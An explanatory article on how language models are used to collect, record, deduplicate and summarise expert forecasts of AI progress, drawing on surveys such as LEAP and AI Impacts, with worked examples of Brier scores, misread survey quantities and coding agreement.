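# Using language models to synthesise expert forecasts and track AI progress

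## Expert forecasts of AI progress and the tasks given to language models

A forecast of AI progress predicts what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them or what the consequences will be, usually with a number and a date. Such forecasts are scattered across academic surveys, standing panels, websites where volunteers predict events, betting markets, blog posts and interviews. They use different definitions, and many become outdated within months. Language models ("models" for short) are AI systems trained to produce text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. They now help gather these forecasts and turn them into a synthesis, which can be a summary, a table or a combined estimate.

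The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has tried this openly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mainly mean systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the draft; human researchers directed them, checked the facts and revised. According to the review, prediction markets and projections from computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of researchers gave a median of 2047 for a related milestone. That is useful to know, but a reader cannot do much with it without knowing whom the survey asked, what it asked them and when. (The answers dated from 2023.)

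### Where the forecasts come from

The 2047 figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, her team invited every author it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI research venues, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part, about 15% of those invited.

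AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains several design choices that affect how to read the numbers. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about catastrophe would have no special reason to reply. The team also paid respondents, to get answers from people with no strong feelings. Most questions went only to a random share of respondents, between 5% and 50%, so a small count beside a question means that few people saw it. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

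The 2047 forecast is for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116, so the wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. The choice of respondents can also make a large difference. In AI Digest's open survey about progress in 2025, which used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, half of the respondents expected it by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior, with 73% claiming some experience in AI and four in five of those having five years or less.

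A survey of this kind records opinion at one moment. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month and is planned to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first results. The panel then had 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in past forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, and panelists give a written rationale with their numerical forecasts. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

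People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who ignore the invitation. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When the answers were reweighted to match the invitation list, the main results barely changed. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can also win prizes for accuracy, which the researcher survey does not offer. Language models already play a small part by scoring the rationales alongside human judges, and the best rationales win prizes. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of rationales, most of them from the public, which partly explains the interest in using language models to read them.

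Anyone can answer questions on forecasting platforms and revise their answers at any time. Metaculus publishes a running "community prediction" for each question. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price, as a share of the payout, serves as the market's probability for that event. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied a LEAP question about the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030.

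Individuals also publish forecasts under their own names. Several heads of AI companies have given dates between 2026 and 2029 for human-level or superhuman AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Such forecasts appear on no fixed schedule and use each writer's own definitions, so anyone tracking them has to watch for changes.

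### Three forms of forecast

Most forecasts from these sources give the probability that an event happens by a certain date, quantiles of some quantity, or the date by which the probability of an event reaches a set level.

In its second wave, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was, by given dates, to solve or substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute singled out in 2000. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

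A quantile is a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below with a given probability. For work hours in 2030, the typical expert gave a one-in-four chance of 9% or less (the 25th percentile), an even chance of 18% or less (the median) and a three-in-four chance of 28% or less (the 75th percentile). Murphy and colleagues also give a range of 9% to 30% for the same question, which covers the middle half of the experts' medians. That range measures how much the experts disagree, while the 9–28% range measures how unsure a typical expert is.

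*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* points out that forecasting tournaments have more often divided a quantity into bands and asked for a probability for each. The Manifold market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* works this way. It showed a probability of 16% for the band from 10% to 15%, 13% for the next band up, and 20% for "Other", beyond the listed bands. The market's median falls between 20% and 25%, somewhat above the experts' 18%.

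One LEAP question in the date form uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. LEAP asked when an AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the researcher survey, some respondents answer in the date form, giving a year for a stated probability, and others answer in the probability form, giving a probability for a stated year.

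Conditional forecasts are harder to summarise and to test. In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together, the two answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), but a summary that left out the condition would suggest 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from a later wave of annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The medians were 1.65 million under slow AI progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. At most one of these two forecasts can be tested, because AI progress cannot be both slow and rapid.

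### How forecasts are scored

A forecast can't be scored without resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question turned out. LEAP's work-hours question will be resolved using a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar one that an appointed panel will choose. Small differences in such rules can make two forecasts incomparable. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, but it requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that mathematicians and an AI found together therefore could not count for Metaculus, though it could for LEAP. The problem is worse for AGI, because human-level AI has at least five working definitions, according to a colleague Sempere cites in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*.

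LEAP lets its own panel decide questions that no outside measurement can settle. In 2030, it will ask panelists whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The first report gave a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario, but readers objected that the question had asked people to predict how the panel would vote. The 23% is the share of panelists whom respondents expect to choose "rapid", and someone could predict that share while thinking rapid progress nearly impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

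The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* questions,

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on three invented questions:

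| Event by June | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Squared gap | Ben's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI passes a set benchmark score | yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A company releases a new chip | no (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| A parliament passes an AI bill | no (0) | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.22 | | 0.14 |

Anna came closer on two of the three but has the worse score, because squaring the errors adds a heavy penalty for a confident miss. The score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a person who states *p* can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. LEAP ties its accuracy prizes to scoring rules with this property.

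The q(1 − q) part depends on the question and not on the forecaster, so raw scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. GJ Open gets around this by ranking people against others who took part in the same set of questions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Luck also makes forecasters hard to compare. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first does better by an average of 0.01 per question, but luck can have a much larger effect on any single question. It takes more than 300 independent questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error.

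Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Someone who knows that 30% of a site's questions resolve "yes" can answer 30% to every question and be well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely than others.

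Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest earned it through strong results on GJ Open. The questions in both were mainly about geopolitics.

### What language models do with forecasts

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. This date is approximate, since later stages of training can include text newer than the stated cutoff. A model's knowledge of AI progress goes out of date quickly. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record for METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. A model answering from memory, with training data up to mid-April, would have given about half the correct figure within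 a month of its cutoff.

Developers deal with this by giving the model a search tool and writing code to connect the two. In a common design, the code sends the model a question with its resolution criteria, collects search queries from it, and fetches the articles. The model then picks out the relevant information and gives a probability several times, and the code averages the answers. The model, search tool, instructions and code together make up a forecasting system. Any accuracy figure applies to the whole system, and the same model may do much worse with a worse search tool.

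People give language models five different tasks with forecasts, and the work-hours question can illustrate all of them.

- Collect: find the forecasts and record them correctly. The entry here is 18%, for US work hours in 2030, the median expert's median, given in 2025, with the study that will settle it.
- Summarise: read the rationales and report why some people expect 9% and others 30%.
- Combine: turn the experts' 18%, the public's 10% and the market's figure into one estimate by a stated rule, which is called aggregation. The rule matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching to medians on the researcher survey's combined curve as high, and has very low confidence that the switch is an improvement.
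- Forecast: give an estimate of the model's own.
- Track: keep the data up to date. LEAP showed its panelists a current level of 2%, from an early version of a paper whose later version implies about 4.1%. Against the old baseline the experts' 18% is a ninefold rise, and against the new one it is a little over fourfold.

A system can do one of these tasks well and another badly. The source document shows whether a model copied a forecast correctly, but only later events show whether the forecast was accurate. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A model that reported the 14% after that would have copied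 the forecast correctly but given its reader a number that had already been exceeded. A system could also misquote every expert it cites and still have an excellent Brier score on elections and interest rates, because the score is calculated only from probabilities and outcomes.

Skill at forecasting general questions may not carry over to questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, were among those who most underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress. A language model might do better or worse than they did, but we can't tell which from its score on geopolitics. The direct test is to score it on questions about AI, but too few of these have resolved. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and a few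 dozen are far too few to distinguish a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%.

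## Collecting forecasts and recording them correctly

A mistake made when collecting forecasts carries over into every summary and combined estimate built on them. It is also hard to notice later, because a year such as 2047 looks equally plausible in a column headed "AGI", "human-level AI" or "all jobs automated". Collecting therefore needs care, even though it looks like the easiest of the five tasks because the forecasts already exist and only have to be found and copied.

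Collecting and recording forecasts takes four steps: searching, choosing a source for each forecast, extracting the forecast into a record with fixed fields, and removing duplicates. Someone who asks a chatbot when experts expect AGI sees only the combined result and can't tell whether each step was done correctly. Having the model return a table with one row per forecast, including the passage each number came from, is safer because a person or another program can check the rows.

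### Searching and choosing a source

Most forecasts appear in several places. A search for LEAP's results can bring up the full report, the Forecasting Research Institute's posts, readers' blogs, news sites and copies of the report on unrelated websites. The number is often the same in all of them, but the wording around it differs.

News articles tend to loosen definitions. TIME (2024) reported that researchers saw a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans in "almost every task" by 2027. The researchers had answered a question about every task, which is a stricter standard.

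Academic papers can be poor sources too. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) has a table of AGI predictions by well-known people. It lists 2028–2030 for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and gives the source as "Various statements (2025)". The entry doesn't show what Hinton meant by AGI, how likely he thought it was, or whether the two years came from the same statement. A model that finds such a table should look for the original statement behind each entry and leave the entry out if it can't find one.

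For surveys, the full report is usually the best source, because shorter posts drop qualifications. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment makes this complaint about a February 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which summarised when superforecasters expect AI to beat the institute's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objects to the word "bullish" and argues that the full report's findings are very different. The company, which runs GJ Open, has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but a collector can check both sides' claims against the full report.

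The full report can also exist in more than one version. A website unconnected with the institute still hosts a copy of LEAP's first report, with "First released on November 10, 2025" on its front page, that contains an error the institute has since corrected. So a collector should download a report from its publisher, note the version and search for corrections before extracting anything.

### The fields of a record

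Nine fields are enough for most forecasts. The middle column of this table shows the entries for the 2047 forecast from the 2023 researcher survey.

| Field | Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Researchers published at leading AI venues; 2,778 took part, and only some got this question | Presenting volunteers or the public as experts |
| Exact event | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | Swapping one milestone for another |
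| Definition | "Outperform" means better and more cheaply than human workers | Treating everyone's "AGI" as the same thing |
| Quantity asked for | Year by which the probability reaches 50% | Confusing a probability with a share of people, or a median with a mean |
| Value | 2047 (and 10% by 2027) | Losing the range around the central number |
| Date made | October 2023 | Passing off old opinions as current ones |
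| Date published | January 2024 as a preprint, October 2025 in a journal | Counting one survey twice |
| Condition | Science continues without major disruption | Reading an "if" forecast as a plain one |
| Source passage | The sentence with the number, and the wording of the question | Invented or miscopied numbers |

The "quantity" field is easy to fill in incorrectly because a single survey can yield several correct numbers on one subject. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. A model that writes "experts put the risk at 38% to 51%" has reported the share of respondents as the probability of the outcome.

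The 2047 figure needs a similar note. According to AI Impacts, each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers, combined the curves and read off the year at which the combined curve reached 50%. Perhaps no respondent named 2047. A record should show whether a value is someone's answer or was calculated from several people's answers, since a different calculation on the same answers can give a different year.

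The instructions must also allow the model to leave a field blank. Hinton's row in the AGI table has a value and a rough date, but no information for the definition, condition or passage fields. If the instructions require an entry in every field, the model has to guess, and a reader can't tell the guesses from the other entries.

### Removing duplicates

The researcher survey shows why duplicates are hard to catch automatically. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out as a preprint in January 2024 and again in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The journal version lists the authors in a different order and adds two more. A program that identifies papers by their authors and year would treat these as two papers, and a combined estimate would count the same 2,778 people twice.

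Matching forecasts by number doesn't work either. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059 as the 50% year from the 2022 survey. The journal article puts the 2023 result, 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 result, which implies 2060 for the 2022 survey. A program could easily record this one forecast as two. Different forecasts can also share a number. LEAP's first report gives 23% both as the share of experts who expect AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2030, and as a result for a question about overall AI progress. It is safest to match on who answered, when they answered and what event they were forecasting.

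Answers from language models can also be duplicates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the researcher survey's extinction question and averaged five answers from each. The paper warns that these answers aren't independent judgments and probably echo the training data, which include published polls of experts. Adding the models' answers to a table that already contains those polls would partly count the same experts twice.

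### How definitions and wording change the answer

Different participants in the 2023 survey answered questions about two milestones that sound almost identical: high-level machine intelligence, which concerns every task, and full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation. Full automation of labour arrives, as AI Impacts defines it, when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report these results:

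| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% year in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. It is therefore strange that the forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. Different people answered each question, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

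The definition of full automation of labour concerns when machines *could be built*, and the journal article likewise refers to occupations becoming "fully automatable". Neither requires anyone to deploy the machines, so the delay between inventing a technology and putting it to use does not explain the gap. Yet Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND review that language models largely drafted, say full automation of labour requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. The review has the right number and cites the right paper, but it changes what the researchers were forecasting, which makes an odd result look sensible.

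A synthesis should report both dates with their definitions, without hiding the oddity. It should not average them, because the result, around 2081, is not a forecast of either milestone.

Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The effect can be far larger for small probabilities. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When respondents were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

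Wording often explains only part of the difference between two results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the 2023 survey's extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The paper lists several likely reasons. The audience had chosen to attend and was a different population from the researchers. The new question included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, offered bands, whereas the researchers could type any number, and was asked more than two years later. Recording these details lets a reader see that the two results aren't comparable, but not how much each reason contributed, because they all changed at once.

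Rewording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways and got similar answers, according to its FAQ. Since a collector can't know in advance which changes will matter, the record should hold the original wording.

### The date of the answers and the date of publication

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October 2023, the preprint appeared in January 2024 and the journal version appeared in October 2025. A citation normally gives only the year of publication, so "Grace et al., 2025" looks like a survey from 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* said that researchers had released the survey "this month", referring to the journal version. The full article is behind a sign-up form, so a search tool that can't complete the form gets only the headline and the opening, which make two-year-old answers sound new.

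Comparing forecasts made at different times can mislead even when every number is right. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues compared the survey's 2047 with the earlier dates that prediction markets and compute-based projections "now" give. The survey answers were by then more than two years old, and a footnote gives their year as 2023. The researchers' median had moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so some of the gap between researchers and markets may come from the difference in when the forecasts were made. We can't tell how much without newer answers from the researchers.

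AI Impacts had newer answers at that point. It ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. When AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for more recent surveys, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. A collector who sorts by publication date would now wrongly treat the 2024 answers as more recent than LEAP's from the summer of 2025.

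AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly describes the 2024 survey as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. A model that copies this description will repeat the mistake, but it can catch the error if its table includes both surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* states that the panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which makes the date easy to record. If a source doesn't give such dates, the record should mark the publication date as the latest possible date for the answers. Words like "now", "this month" and "the latest survey" should become actual dates during extraction, because the original words will be wrong by the time someone reads the table.

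### How a share of panelists became a probability

A forecast can be misreported before anyone collects it, as happened in LEAP's first report. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario as the best match for AI progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average expert's answer for "rapid" as a "23% chance" of that scenario, and later corrected the wording.

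In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal traces how the meaning of a survey question changed within the report. The question asked for a share of people, but a footnote described it as asking for the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the main text presented the result as the probability of rapid progress itself. Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, had spotted the problem first.

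The difference can be large. Write *p* for a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* for the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* for the share they expect to choose it anyway if it doesn't. (This merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one.) LEAP scores the question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

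Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it comes, but also 20% to choose "rapid" if it doesn't. The best answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Working backwards from an answer of 23% gives very different beliefs, depending on what the forecaster thinks of the panel:

| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
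|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The first version of the report used the two numbers interchangeably, which is valid only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal thinks many people just gave their probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster has said he misread it this way. The corrected wording matches what LEAP asked, but if most respondents misread the question, the original wording may be closer to what they meant. We can't tell from the published averages how many did, so a record of this forecast needs a warning even when it comes from the corrected version.

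The institute asked such a complicated question because it wanted one it could score. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also argued that its main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence and that this error doesn't greatly affect them. That is a fair defence of the report, and titotal agrees that the criticism concerns one question out of 18. But the 23% was the number in the report that came closest to answering the question most readers have, so they were most likely to repeat it.

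When a model collects forecasts from the first version, it enters "rapid AI progress by 2030" as the event, "probability" as the quantity and 23% as the value, and copies the sentence from the main text as the source passage. The model has recorded the passage correctly, so checking the record against it won't reveal that the 23% isn't a probability. The summary then wrongly gives experts' probability of rapid progress as 23%, and a combined estimate averages that figure with real probabilities from other sources.

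Something similar did happen with LEAP's results. According to an automatically generated summary under the institute's announcement, experts gave very rapid progress "only a 23% chance". The institute corrected the announcement, but the summary kept the old reading. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the results in December, used the corrected wording, in which 23% is the share of panelists. A model that searches for the results may find either reading, and it can choose the wrong one if it settles the conflict by counting pages.

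Checking the wording of the question in the report's appendix would have exposed the error. The source-passage field should therefore hold the question as well as the sentence with the result. The record also needs the text of the scenarios, since the labels alone can mislead. Bouchard points out that LEAP's "slow" scenario already has household robots that load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, while the Metaculus median for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. It would therefore be a mistake to read "28% slow" as a forecast of stagnation.

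### When a model answers from memory

A model that doesn't search can only repeat what was in its training data. If asked in October 2026 for the latest survey of AI researchers, a model with a training cutoff that summer would have returned the 2023 survey and missed the results published in September. It may also get older forecasts wrong. The first version of the LEAP report was online for several weeks before it was corrected, and a training set can easily contain both versions, along with commentary on the first.

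When the training data don't contain the answer, some models decline to answer and others make something up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model can't answer correctly on which it guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had a rate of 59%, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

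These figures are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models are each asked to fill in 100 records from memory, and each correctly recalls 60 of the forecasts. The first, with a rate of 59%, would invent about 24 entries and leave 16 blank. The second, with a rate of 4%, would invent one or two and leave the rest blank. The second table is much more useful, because the collector can see which forecasts still need to be found. In practice the models also differ in how much they recall correctly, so the rate alone doesn't show which would produce more correct entries. It also doesn't measure how accurately a model copies from a page it has just opened.

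A collector can avoid most of this by instructing the model to take values only from pages it has opened and to write "not found" otherwise. Ordinary code can then check that the quoted passage appears word for word on the page, which catches invented quotations with almost no effort. It doesn't catch real passages that the model misinterpreted or that were wrong to begin with.

### Citation errors in a finished review

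Sarma and colleagues are unusually open about the mistakes language models made while drafting a review of AI forecasts. The first drafts relied on what the models had learned in training. Some citations had the wrong publication year, some quotations were attributed to the wrong author, and some references pointed to the wrong version of a paper or to papers that did not exist. The drafts also contained outdated information, merged distinct concepts and overstated the confidence expressed in the sources.

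Nearly all of these errors would damage a table of forecasts. Using the wrong version of the LEAP report would turn a share of panelists into a probability, and recording the wrong year would make a forecast from 2023 look current. Merging two concepts could put 2116 in the row where 2047 belongs. The team does not say how many references it checked or how many were wrong, so its account shows what can go wrong but gives no error rate. The models it used are also about a year old, and a system that searches before it writes should invent fewer papers.

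The team checked references throughout the drafting, and at the end each co-author independently checked every one, using a mix of language models and unaided reading. They found no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis, and they are confident that any remaining errors don't materially affect the conclusions. Yet the review wrongly describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. Checking the reference would not have revealed this error, because the paper exists and the figure of 2116 is correct. Finding it required comparing the sentence with the survey's definition.

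## Summarising experts' reasons and disagreements

A table of forecasts shows what experts expect but not why. Two experts may both expect AI to assist with only 9% of US work hours in 2030, one because she thinks AI systems will stay unreliable and the other because he thinks employers will be slow to use good ones. News of a more reliable system should lead the first expert to raise her forecast, but not the second.

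Experts also write more than most people have time to read. Murphy and colleagues report that in LEAP's first three waves, the experts alone wrote over 460,000 words of rationales, with an average of 92 words per rationale. Reading all of these roughly 5,000 rationales, at two minutes each, would take about four working weeks.

### Prose summaries and counted themes

A language model can summarise experts' rationales in two ways. It can read them together and write a few paragraphs of prose, or it can read them one at a time and mark which themes from a fixed list appear in each, after which an ordinary program counts the marks. Social scientists call this marking "coding", and they did it by hand long before language models existed.

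Here are six invented rationales for a forecast that some AI company will automate most of its own research by the end of 2030:

| Expert | Probability | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | AI agents improve every few months and I see nothing to stop them. |
| B | 60% | Agents are improving fast. If chip supply keeps growing, this happens. |
| C | 55% | Likely, provided governments don't step in. |
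| D | 30% | Agents are getting very good at code, but they can't tell which experiments are worth running. |
| E | 25% | There won't be enough chips after 2028. |
| F | 5% | These systems don't learn from experience, and making them bigger won't fix that. |

A model asked for a one-sentence summary might write that experts expect companies to automate most AI research by 2030 because agents are improving quickly, although some point to chip shortages and poor research judgement. Each part has some basis in the table, but the summary is misleading. Only three of the six experts think the event is more likely than not, and the median forecast is 42.5%. Two of those three attach a condition, so only A plainly expects it. The summary also omits F, who has the most extreme forecast and gives a reason nobody else does.

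Coding the same rationales gives this:

| Theme | Experts | Detail that the coding keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are improving fast | A, B, D | D agrees but still gives 30% |
| Chip supply | B, E | A condition for B, a prediction of shortage for E |
| Government action | C | A condition |
| Weak research judgement | D | |
| No learning from experience | F | Held firmly, at 5% |

The details in the last column are there only because the instructions asked for them. A count alone would show two mentions of chips but not that B and E disagree about them. Counts also depend on which reasons are on the list. If nobody had thought to include learning from experience, F's reason would have ended up under "other". Counts can also miss views that experts hold but don't mention. A says nothing about chips, for example, and may or may not worry about them. Prose is better at explaining how an argument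 works, so it is useful to combine it with counts that show how common each view is.

In the 2023 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, and coded the answers into standard job categories. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many AI researchers therefore named work close to their own. A summary written to tell a sensible overall story could easily leave that out.

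Counting people also stops the longest writers from dominating. A model that reads everything at once may give more weight to whoever wrote more, and a reader of its summary couldn't tell. Experts wrote only a little over a quarter of LEAP's 1.7 million words. Superforecasters tend to write longer rationales, with 47% of theirs running past 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

LEAP's own model judges have the narrower job of helping to score rationales for prizes. The scores rate the quality of each person's argument and don't measure how many others share it. A summary built from the top-scoring rationales would therefore present well-argued views that may not be common.

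### Agreement with human coders

The usual check on a model's coding is to have people code some of the same texts and see how often they agree. The agreement rate can be high while the summary is badly wrong. Suppose a human coder finds worries about chips in 40 of 200 rationales, and two models code the same set:

| | Worries missed | Worries wrongly added | Agreement with the human | Total count |
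|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 10 | 90% | 40 |
| Model Y | 20 | 0 | 90% | 20 |

Models X and Y each make 20 errors when counting the worries in experts' rationales. X's errors cancel out, so its total is right. Y reports half the true number because all its errors are undercounts, perhaps because it overlooks worries that experts express tentatively. More rationales wouldn't help, because Y would still miss half of the worries.

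Rare views are the easiest to lose. If 10 of 100 experts hold a view and a model never marks it, the model still agrees with the human coder 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the observed agreement is 0.9. Chance agreement is also 0.9, because the model always answers "no" and the human answers "no" 90% of the time. Kappa is therefore zero, as it should be for a model that has found none of the ten.

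*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gives some evidence that models' errors do run in one direction. It compared models' and experts' answers to set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 long answers. But all the models left things out, and they tended to omit the same things. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted the least. If models miss the same things, asking a second model what the first one missed will help less than one might hope.

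The smaller models' distortions also followed a pattern. Only four of GPT-5 Nano's seven were distinct, because it repeated some misreadings of a paper's methods across questions. It is also easier to mark answers to set questions about a paper than to judge an expert's stance, which may be only partly stated. There seems to be no published test of how well models code experts' reasons for their AI forecasts, so anyone using a model for this needs their own human-coded sample to check it against.

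### Summaries that claim more than the source

The most detailed evidence on prose summaries comes from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, drawn equally from general science and medical journals, and the rest were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

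They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result. It can drop the quantity, so that a finding about certain patients becomes one about patients in general. It can also change the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. They checked only whether the original had made the broader claim, not whether it was true.

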